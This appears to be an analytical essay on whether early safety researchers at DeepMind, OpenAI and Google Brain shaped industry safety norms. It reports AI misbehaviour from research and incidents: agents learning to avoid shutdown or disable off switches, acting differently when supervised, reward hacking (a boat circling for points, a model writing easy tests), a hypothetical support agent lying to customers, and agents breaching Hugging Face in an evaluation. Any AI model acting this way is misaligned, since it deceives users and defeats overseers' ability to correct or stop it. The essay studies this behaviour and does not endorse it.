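# Early safety researchers inside AI labs and the norms they set

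## What it takes to credit a practice to early safety researchers

Early safety researchers were the people who worked on catastrophic or long-term risk from AI inside DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain between about 2016 and 2018. DeepMind is a London company that Google bought in 2014, OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015, and Google Brain was a research group within Google that merged with DeepMind in 2023. The group included policy staff with the same worry as well as machine-learning researchers. People who write about the industry often credit them with practices that are now common at AI companies:

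- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model towards outputs that people prefer.
- Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size or by group of users, and studying the effects between steps.
- Red-teaming means having people or programs attack a system on purpose, to find its failures before others do.
- A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as help to make a weapon.
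- A scaling policy, or frontier safety framework, is a company's written commitment tying stated safeguards to stated levels of dangerous capability.
- A model card is a published document on a model's uses, tests and limits. A system card covers the deployed product and its safeguards as well.

It is hard to check whether early safety researchers deserve credit for a practice, because the companies they worked at also had founders who worried about AI risk and commercial reasons to make AI systems behave. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, note that reducing large-scale AI risk was an important motive in the founding of all three companies they studied: OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff set up in 2021. Even without a safety team, people with similar concerns would still be in charge. Motives are also hard to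 separate for RLHF, which researchers first developed for safety but which also makes chatbots more useful to customers. Even if every large company uses it today, that alone doesn't show which motive led them to adopt it.

### Who counts, and what counts as a norm

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains large, general AI models. A frontier lab is one whose models are among the most capable. Delaney and colleagues make a similar distinction by cost, looking mainly at companies whose models take tens of millions of dollars' worth of computation to train. A safety team is a standing group of lab employees whose assigned job is to find or reduce harm from AI systems. This label is loose because no clear boundary separates research that makes a model safer from research that makes it more capable.

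Existential-safety researchers are mainly concerned that advanced AI could permanently harm or end human civilisation, while AI ethics researchers are mainly concerned with harm that AI systems do to people now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Either group might want a lab to test a model and publish the results, so a published test report is not by itself a sign of existential-safety influence.

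A norm is a practice that labs expect of themselves and one another, and a lab that skips it has to explain why. Many things that labs do regularly are only habits, which a lab can quietly stop without anyone asking why.

### Four claims in one sentence

"Early safety researchers gave us red-teaming" could mean any of these:

1. They originated the practice: nobody was doing it, at least not with AI models, until they thought of it.
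2. They brought it forward in time: it would have come anyway, but later.
3. They shaped its content: labs would have had something under the same name, aimed at different harms.
4. They made it last: labs would have tried it and dropped it.

One of these claims can be true without the others. A researcher who borrows an old idea from another field and gets a lab to adopt it three years early has sped up its adoption without originating it. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) helps separate the claims. It factors the value of any lasting feature of the world into significance, which is its average value per unit of time, and persistence, which is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far that value depends on a particular agent's decision. Shaping a practice's content changes its significance, and making it last changes its persistence,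 but originating it need not change anything. If someone else would have come up with the practice a month later, the inventor can be credited with being first but with little else.

Some defenders of the content claim give up the other three fairly readily. On LessWrong, a web forum where people have long discussed AI risk, a contributor who writes as evalu said they could easily imagine people taking up AI safety without the early advocates. In evalu's view, those advocates added a habit of careful reasoning, without which able people would have drifted towards whatever ideas spread most easily. One reader replied that subcultures commonly think of themselves as virtuous in this way, so members should discount the feeling. Another guessed that without the early advocates, AI safety would have shrunk to product safety, with models that follow instructions and little attention to what happens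 if a very capable model stops following them.

The discount seems right for claims about a community's reasoning, which outsiders can hardly measure. The guess about product safety is easier to check because labs put their testing policies in writing. A policy with thresholds for weapons development or loss of control is visibly different from one about offensive replies.

### The test

Four questions help to sort the practices.

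1. Is there a documented link from a person to the practice? A name on the first paper counts, and so does a memo or a policy's list of contributors. Later recollections count for less, since people who built a career on an idea have reason to remember themselves as important to it.
2. Was an independent source moving towards the practice, and when? The source might be computer security, AI ethics research, a regulator or a large customer. The date matters as much as the existence of the source, because it gives an estimate of when the practice would have arrived anyway.
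3. Did labs without such people adopt it, and did they copy it? A lab that arrived at the practice alone is good evidence that the early safety researchers were replaceable. A lab that copied OpenAI's version is evidence of their reach.
4. Does the content bear the mark of their concerns? Catastrophic misuse, deception by models and loss of human control are the obvious marks. A practice aimed only at rude or inaccurate output could have come from any product team.

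A documented link supports the claim that someone originated a practice, but it doesn't show whether the practice would have appeared the next year anyway. Distinctive content is good evidence that the researchers shaped what the practice involves, but weak evidence that they affected when it appeared. The claim that they made it last needs different evidence: what labs did once the practice cost them money or delayed a launch.

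### Counting the years

A rough calculation can put a number on the claim about timing. That number, years advanced, is how much earlier a practice appeared than it would have in the counterfactual, where the early safety researchers were not in the labs.

Take an invented example. A practice appears in 2022. Without the researchers, it has a 70% chance of appearing in 2024 and a 30% chance of not appearing by 2030. In the likelier case the researchers gained two years of the practice. In the other case they gained eight, if we stop counting in 2030. The expected gain is

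0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 1.4 + 2.4 = 3.8 years.

More than 60% of that total comes from the less likely case. If p is the chance that the practice does not appear by 2030, the expected gain in years is 2(1 − p) + 8p, or 2 + 6p. Each increase of ten percentage points in p therefore adds 0.6 years.

| Chance of not appearing by 2030 | Expected years advanced |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 |
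| 50% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 6.2 |

Two people could agree on every document in the case and still reach answers 2.4 years apart if one put p at 10% and the other put it at 50%. Nobody observes p, and the closest thing to evidence about it is the behaviour of labs that had no early safety researchers and no one to copy.

The end date matters too. If we count to 2040 and assume that a practice missing in 2030 never arrives, the same example gives 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 18 = 6.8 years. If labs instead abandon the practice in 2027, regardless of who started it, the gain falls to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 years. A figure for years advanced therefore always depends on a hidden assumption about how long the practice lasts. It also gives a year of a careless version the same weight as a year of a good one.

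Counterfactuals also mislead when several parties contribute to the same result. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses the example of calculus. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so the counterfactual impact of each is zero, even though they did invent it. Counterfactuals can also assign too much credit. Suppose two donors each give $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project needs both gifts, so each donor is counterfactually responsible for all 15 units, and the credit adds up to 30.

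Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory that averages what a party adds over every order in which the parties could have joined. The donor who joins first adds nothing and the donor who joins second adds 15, so each gets 7.5. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each copy GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, and give it away. If a single release is enough to do the harm, each of the ten can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the harm.

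If security engineers and early safety researchers would each have brought a good practice into the labs without the other, the estimate of how many years either group advanced it is zero. A group can get a zero because it was replaceable, even if it contributed to the practice. If a practice needed both a researcher to propose it and an executive to approve it, the researcher and the executive will each appear responsible for all of it.

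Shapley values depend on how one divides up the parties. If the safety team counts as one party and the executive as another, and both were necessary, the executive gets half the credit. If the team counts as three necessary people, the executive gets a quarter. This makes Shapley values better suited to sharing out praise than to writing history. Years advanced more directly measures what labs would be missing today, as long as readers don't take a low number as a judgement on the people.

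### An imagined history without the advocates

David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, has imagined a much larger counterfactual, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and persistent writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or to the people who would lead DeepMind and OpenAI. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never become worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Engineers still develop the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because they need it for machine translation. Around 2021, cloud companies start to sell large language models as routine infrastructure. Training on human preferences looks expensive, and the companies assume that a compliance department can add a blocklist later.

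Failures follow in 2025. A telecoms firm scores its support agent on how fast it closes tickets, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. Firms respond by adding dashboards. By 2026 companies train on human preferences, but vendors sell the result as "variance control". A few labs study badly specified objectives because downtime costs money. Scaling starts late and then moves very fast. By 2028 people regard safety as urgent, but it is probably too late.

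Manheim argues against the view that early advocates did harm by drawing talent and money into AI. He thinks this view assumes that someone would have worked on safety anyway. He acknowledges that a story is not evidence, but his is useful for separating the question of whether a practice would have developed without those advocates from the questions of when and why. In the story, other people come up with training on human preferences, but they do it years late and to reduce customer complaints.

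Probably the best reply came from a reader who argued that the ideas were already widespread. Introductory philosophy courses covered thinking machines, Deep Blue's chess victory was a major cultural event, robot takeovers were common in science fiction, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were projecting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but many others were pursuing similar opportunities. The reader guessed that the world of 2025 would look much the same, with AI progress perhaps six months to a year behind and less work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend.

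Manheim answered that people who argue this way treat technology as predetermined. He pointed out that solar power languished for a couple of decades without excitement or market pressure, and that labs that began with safety in mind still differ from those that did not. He granted that engineers would have fixed many of the same faults, but doubted that they would have seen them as one problem. A team that thinks of its model as a clever text predictor will treat each failure as an error rate to reduce, and has no reason to prepare for a system with goals.

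Another reader suggested that companion chatbot makers would have scaled up language models, some users would have been harmed, and politicians would then have asked what values the models held. The reader conceded that this was unlikely, given how little anyone had done about Meta's misbehaving chatbots.

Even the sceptical reader expects less alignment work in a world without the advocates, while denying that AI itself would have developed very differently. But Manheim's scenario removes the founders, the companies and the public argument, as well as a few employees. The question about early safety researchers is narrower. What would DeepMind and OpenAI have done with the same founders but no safety team? Founders who already worried about catastrophe might well have hired someone else with the same worries within a year or two. That lowers the likely number of years by which the early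 researchers brought a practice forward, but we can't tell from Manheim's story by how much.

### Would companies have paid for the work anyway?

A more general argument against crediting the researchers, which doesn't require imagining a different history, is that their work may only replace safety work the company would have bought anyway. Safety work protects a company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so a company will pay for some of it out of self-interest. In a simple model, it keeps paying until the last dollar spent on safety earns as much as the last dollar spent on making models more capable. If that point comes at 100 units of safety work and conscientious employees supply 30, the company buys 70 and the total stays at 100. The employees change the total only if they supply more than 100 units or do work the company would never have bought.

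Delaney and colleagues add some data to the argument. They list three incentives for a company to do safety research: reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the resulting product. They sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. Research on making better use of human feedback, the area with the clearest commercial benefit, accounted for 39% of the papers. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, came next at 24%. They also identified three areas with few or no papers (three in total) where they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much: deliberately building small examples of misbehaving models, safety in groups of interacting AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start.

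This roughly fits the commercial argument, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left the values of staff and leaders out of their analysis, and all three companies had safety-minded founders, so the sample contains no purely commercial lab for comparison. They also counted only published papers, and a company may not publish its most commercially valuable safety work.

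Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. In 2017 neither OpenAI nor DeepMind sold a language model to the public, so they had little product reputation for safety work to protect. Commercial interest in safety grows with sales and visible failures. It rose again after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. A lab that waited for commercial reasons would have adopted many of the same practices later, and the years-advanced figure is meant to estimate that expected delay.

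Some safety research also runs against a company's interests. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that economic incentives may keep labs from thoroughly studying or publicising findings that could hurt a product's sales or its treatment by regulators. One of its examples is Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots that faces lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged self-harm among teenagers. If that is right, commercial incentives are most likely to produce research without safety researchers when it improves the product, and least likely when it might stop a launch. The paper also criticises labs' risk disclosures for dwelling on malicious users and ignoring harm from profitable, ordinary use. Commercial self-interest would produce that pattern, but quite possibly a safety team that cared mostly about catastrophe would too, so the content of a practice has to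 be considered together with its dates and authors.

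## How DeepMind got a safety team

Shane Legg was worried about catastrophic AI before he co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, now its chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), was about how to define intelligence mathematically, and he ended it by considering the dangers of a machine far more intelligent than people. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he named AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

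A founder with Legg's worries could probably have replaced any single safety hire. But Legg also did some of the research, co-writing two of the team's 2017 papers, including one with OpenAI on training agents from human preferences. If he counts as an early safety researcher, which seems right, then DeepMind's safety team owes its existence to one. Otherwise, much of the credit goes to a founder outside that group.

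The founders acted on the worry by trying to limit what an owner could do with DeepMind's technology and by hiring people to work on the technical problem.

### The ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million and agreed to set up an ethics and safety board as part of the deal. DeepMind seems to have demanded the board. A few days after the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and early DeepMind investor, later told The Guardian that Google's offer wasn't the best in purely financial terms, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee its work (*Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*). Tallinn also said he hadn't been privy to the negotiations, so his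 account is better evidence of what people close to DeepMind believed than of what the contract required.

The public learned of the board only through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. In January 2016 a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would publish anything about it. Hassabis replied that the company had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that for now it was meant to educate its own members. A year later DeepMind still would not tell the newspaper who sat on the board, what they discussed or whether they had officially met.

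According to later press accounts, the board had met in 2015 at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, with Musk among the outside members. Little came of the meeting, and by December Musk had helped start OpenAI, a direct competitor. If these accounts are right, the answer Hassabis gave a month later was generous.

DeepMind was more open about its separate panel for health projects than about its main board. The panel had named members, first met in June 2016, and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Suleyman said its members would be unpaid and could speak freely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom nevertheless defended the secrecy around the main board. He thought a body concerned with long-term problems should prioritize doing its work well over doing it quickly, and he couldn't think of another small group that had set up a mechanism to control how its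 buyer used its inventions.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating with Google for more autonomy, the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021. One of their ideas was a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups, on the grounds that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, in *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore a good source for what the founders wanted, but probably a weaker one for why Google refused.

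Attempts to control DeepMind's work from above therefore gave no outside body power over Google's AI. DeepMind opened a research unit called Ethics and Society in 2017, but the unit had no authority over the parent company. The founders' bargaining position was strongest before the sale, when they could still choose another buyer. Afterwards they were asking their employer to give up control of something it had paid for.

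### The first safety researchers

The research team has a clearer record, although its exact start date seems not to be public. Business Insider reported that DeepMind had hired Viktoriya Krakovna, Jan Leike and Pedro Ortega into its AI safety group, but said it was unclear when the group had formed. Krakovna wrote on Twitter that she had just joined the group, so it existed in some form when the three arrived in 2016. Laurent Orseau, a DeepMind research scientist, was publishing on safety by June of that year. The group may have begun as a name for work that Orseau, Legg and a few others were already doing.

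Two of the three recruits came from organisations concerned with human extinction. Krakovna had a doctorate in statistics from Harvard and had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with the physicist Max Tegmark and the DeepMind investor Tallinn. In *Victoria Krakovna*, a profile on the institute's website, she says she became convinced of the importance of AI safety through the rationality community, the loose network of people around LessWrong. Leike was a research associate at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Ortega, whose background was more conventional, had a machine-learning doctorate from Cambridge and applied ideas from information theory and statistical mechanics to decision-making.

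In Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, Leike said that the field most lacked people with machine-learning doctorates and that his team would love to hire more of them. This complicates the argument that Legg would simply have hired someone else. Even a founder with money and a strong interest in the problem needs candidates, and in 2016 very few people both knew machine learning and took the problem seriously.

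### An off switch the agent does not learn to avoid

Orseau wrote the first of the group's well-known papers with Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which had publicised Armstrong's praise for Google's ethics board in 2014. Armstrong was also an associate of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI announced the paper as joint work in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

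*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) uses the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. Ignoring the time spent going out, an outdoor job is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. Because the robot learns from the interventions as if they were part of the task, it learns to stay inside, even though its owner wants the boxes brought in and has set the rewards correctly.

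Newspapers called the paper Google's "big red button". Such a button is easy to build, but it is hard to stop the agent from learning to avoid it or seek it out.

Earlier proposals, including one of Armstrong's own, gave the agent extra reward to make up for the reward it lost when interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong instead have the operator temporarily replace the agent's behaviour. Their scheme has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a substitute behaviour such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff, and a probability, θ, that the interruption takes effect. When it does, the agent follows the substitute behaviour, and the learning algorithm processes those actions as if the agent had chosen them. The agent is safely interruptible if, after many interruptions, it still learns to act as well as it could if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

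An agent that maximises the reward it will actually get doesn't meet this definition. Orseau and Armstrong prove this with a small example. In state 1, the agent can take a cautious action, which gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it there, or a better action, which gives 1 and leads to state 2. State 2 also gives 1, unless an operator interrupts and forces an action that gives 0. Each reward counts half as much as one received a step earlier, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2.

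| Behaviour | Total value |
| --- | --- |
| Better action, no interruptions | 2.0 |
| Better action, interruptions at least half the time in state 2 | at most 1.75 |
| Cautious action, never reaching state 2 | 1.8 |

Even if no one programs the agent to avoid being stopped, once interruptions are frequent it earns the most reward by giving up 0.1 per step to stay where no operator will interrupt it.

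Whether a learning agent falls into this trap depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate how much future reward each action brings in each state. After every step, they update that estimate using the reward just received plus the estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the agent actually takes. If a person forces the robot to stop, the stop therefore affects Sarsa's estimates but not Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

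One condition is that the agent must keep trying every action in every state, and constant interruptions would prevent that. So θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it, which means the button must sometimes fail early in training. They prove that setting θ to 1 − c/log(t) after t steps is sufficient. If c is 1, a press would still have no effect about 7% of the time after a million steps, though a smaller c reduces that.

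They also extend the result to an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in every deterministic computable environment. No one could build such an agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently intelligent learner must resist being shut down. The result is narrower than the newspaper coverage suggested. It assumes that the designers specified the reward correctly, and it covers only what the agent learns from interruptions. Yudkowsky, in *Interruptibility*, calls the paper groundbreaking but treats the problem as part of a larger one, corrigibility, which means building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct their mistakes.

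Armstrong and MIRI researchers were working on the idea in 2015 without DeepMind. The collaboration with DeepMind added a definition in standard reinforcement learning terms, which other researchers could use. By April 2017, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* had extended it to groups of agents.

### Small worlds with hidden scores

All three of the 2016 recruits, along with Orseau and Legg, helped write the team's next well-known paper, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). *AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced eight kinds of test in which an agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. The agent usually earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps.

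In each world, the agent sees a reward and learns from it. The researchers also keep a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what they actually want. Leike and colleagues call a world a robustness problem if the reward and the performance score are the same, since the agent then only has to cope with difficult conditions, such as a change of surroundings or an adversary. If the two differ, the agent has an incomplete description of its task, which they call a specification problem.

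In the off-switch world, the direct path to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. A longer path crosses a button that disables the tile. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the longer one takes 15. The direct path then earns 40 half the time and about −100 the other half, an average of about −30, while the longer path always earns 35. The agent's reward therefore favours pressing the button. The hidden score counts only episodes without an interruption, so it favours the direct path, 40 to 35.

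In another world, a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest path pushes the box somewhere it can't be moved back from, and the hidden score drops by 5 if the box ends up against a wall and by 10 if it ends up in a corner. A third world has a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. Leike and colleagues compare behaving differently under supervision to the diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

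"AI Safety Gridworlds" tested two recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but they did badly on the hidden score in the specification problems and struggled to reach the maximum in the robustness problems. Rainbow descends from Q-learning, but the 2016 proof doesn't cover it in the off-switch world, because that proof applies when an operator overrides the agent's action, and here the interruption is part of the board.

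One fair objection is that no agent could do well on a score it never sees. Leike and colleagues concede that the tests can look unfair, and they expected the failures because neither algorithm has a mechanism for handling such problems. They reply that real designers will often leave things out of a reward, and that an algorithm that is unsafe in such a simple setting is unlikely to be safe in a complicated one. That seems right, but it makes the tests a minimum check, and passing them would be little evidence that a more capable system is safe.

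The choice of problems is stronger evidence of influence than the results. Leike and colleagues say they selected the problems with very powerful future agents in mind. A product team in 2017 had no commercial reason to test whether software would disable its own off switch or behave differently when watched.

### An advisory team

The group that grew from these hires is now Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Its head, Rohin Shah, described the team to Wiblin in an interview recorded in December 2025 and released in June 2026. The team is mainly in London and is expanding in the San Francisco Bay Area. Shah was the lead author of its long-term plan, "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security". Filan (2025) discussed the plan with one of its roughly 30 authors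 in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. The plan assumes that AI improves fairly smoothly as computing power and labour increase, so the team can anticipate the next problems and prepare for them.

Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, is plausible enough to work on but unlikely. His team still studies the problems that the gridworlds illustrated. It has published tests of whether models can act stealthily and recognise the situation they are in, and has shown a way to discourage reward hacking, which is earning a high score by cheating. For example, a model might write easy tests for its own code and then write poor code that passes them. If the trainers reward the tests only for how good they look, and judge the code separately, the model gains nothing from making the tests easy. The team's work has otherwise moved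 towards engineering. Shah said that over the last year or two he has needed people who will build an obvious safety measure into Gemini, Google's main AI model, more than people who want to find the ideal one.

The team cannot veto a launch. If Shah thinks a model is unsafe, he tells his manager, Anca Dragan, who used to head safety and now co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she raises the concern one level higher and recommends against the launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both.

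Shah objects to the idea that a safety team needs a veto, because it treats the company as an adversary. He suggests thinking of the company as apathetic instead. Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to languages, and a change made for safety can damage any of the others. In his view, the company cares about safety but can make only a few safety changes at a time, so a proposal has the best chance if it comes with evidence that it won't break anything else. This is a sensible way to get things done under well-meaning managers, but it offers little protection if they stop being well-meaning, which the 2014 board was supposed to guard against.

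Shah said that tests for present-day harm, such as whether a model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, have to come before every launch. If the results are bad enough, Google DeepMind does not launch. For dangerous capabilities, the company may instead rely on tests of an earlier model and a safety margin, an approach it set out in its Frontier Safety Framework. So the strictest requirement before a launch covers harms that an ordinary product team would also want to prevent.

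Shah also recalled an internal survey that asked Google DeepMind researchers what had changed their minds about safety. With one exception, he said, they named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. This is one manager's memory of unpublished answers, but it counts against the idea that the safety team won over its colleagues by argument. More likely, they changed their minds because the models improved, and the safety team already had people and research ready when that happened.

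Shah doesn't want the public to rely on the good sense of people like him, so he favours outside auditors with enough access to check a company's evaluations and publish what they find, perhaps with redactions. DeepMind's founders had leverage when they asked Google for outside oversight in 2014, because they hadn't yet sold the company. Shah has no comparable leverage, and he is unsure whether this kind of auditing is politically achievable.

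## How OpenAI got a safety team

OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about safety for months before they announced the company in December 2015, but they started it without a safety team. That May, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought almost certainly no one could, and if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. In June he proposed a lab that would build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a "first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to all of it.

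The founders feared both uncontrollable AI and AI controlled by Google. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won. In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk they shared his worry that Demis Hassabis could use AGI to create a dictatorship, and added that Musk shouldn't be able to create one either. A rival lab might prevent a dictatorship, but technical safety research does little to prevent one, so fear of Google explains OpenAI's founding better than it explains the safety team.

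Many of these emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing its leaders of betraying a promise to run it as a nonprofit for everyone's benefit. In his testimony in April 2026, Musk traced the story to Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over machines, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk ultimately cared about winning the AI race with Google, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The emails are better evidence than either account, because both accounts come from parties to a lawsuit, ten years after the events. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), so it never had to choose between the accounts, and the verdict didn't settle what the founders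 had promised.

### Founding plans without safety researchers

A few weeks before the launch, Altman emailed Musk that he planned for OpenAI's bylaws to require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. Researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The email (OpenAI, 2024) is not evidence of what the final bylaws contained, but it is evidence that a founder intended to hold back dangerous technology before OpenAI employed anyone to study it.

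The public announcement put more weight on sharing. Conn (2015) reproduced the text in *OpenAI Announced* for the Future of Life Institute on the day of the launch. In that copy, the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the copy now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) lacks the word "safely". The founders named nine engineers and scientists, including themselves, and announced $1 billion in pledges. They acknowledged that human-level AI could do great damage "if built or used incorrectly", but mentioned no plans for safety research.

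The founders didn't intend to share everything forever. In January 2016, Musk forwarded them a message from someone who thought that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. In an email later quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added that sharing everything was good for recruitment for the time being, and Musk replied "Yup".

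Even after OpenAI hired safety researchers, its plans could leave out their work. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be in the business of building safe AGI: the best AI results every year, 5,000 graphics processors instead of 600, growth from 55 staff to 200 by January 2020, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list didn't include safety research. The closest the email came was a progress report on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Sutskever expected OpenAI to solve that problem completely by the end of August, which was far too optimistic.

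### Five problems for a cleaning robot

OpenAI got much of its early safety agenda from a paper that researchers at four institutions wrote together. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), had six authors. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, and John Schulman, one of the founders, at OpenAI. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

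- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, and its reward covers only the cleaning.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people don't have time to answer a question about every object.
- Safe exploration: while trying out new ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
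- Distributional shift: the robot learned its habits in an office and repeats them on a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the robot the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check it often. With safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, and the harm comes from how the robot learns or from what its training left out.

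A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. One general remedy is to penalise any difference between the room now and the room at the start. The robot would then also try to stop other people from changing the room. A designer could instead compare the room with how it would look if the robot had stood still, but a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may also do harm.

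Amodei and colleagues also considered limiting the robot's empowerment, a measure from information theory of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes has two settings, so it adds at most one bit of empowerment despite its huge effect. A robot with an incentive to reduce its empowerment might also smash the vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

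### Why "accidents" appealed to researchers

Much of the public discussion of AI risk at the time concerned superintelligent machines. Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss the problem productively without such extreme scenarios, which can lead to imprecise speculation. They wrote instead about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They described these accidents in terms of the field's ordinary methods, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, and chose problems that researchers could run experiments on straight away.

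A machine-learning researcher could now work on reward hacking without holding any opinion about human extinction, and could publish results that sceptical colleagues could check. That probably made safety more respectable, though it's hard to measure by how much. Researchers could adopt the vocabulary without becoming any more worried, but it certainly spread. DeepMind turned several of the problems into gridworld tests the following year. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes the list as a commonly cited taxonomy, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the cleaning robot to explain what can go wrong.

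Focusing on accidents also narrowed the subject. Amodei and colleagues said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness and economics, but set it aside as a different class of problem. Their definition also excluded deliberate misuse. Because they chose everyday examples, their concern about very powerful AI is harder to see in the paper than in the gridworlds. The paper mentions only briefly that agents might stop people from shutting them down.

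The claim that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" brought research forward is strongest for side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight. Less research already existed on the first two and, to some extent, on the third. Amodei and colleagues noted that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizeable literature. Engineers who wanted reliable robots or image classifiers would have continued that work without the paper.

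### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI soon had a real case of reward hacking, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in a December 2016 post on its blog, "Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild". OpenAI had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players usually try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, and the agent learned to maximise points.

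The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each turn to hit them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race. The agent still scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

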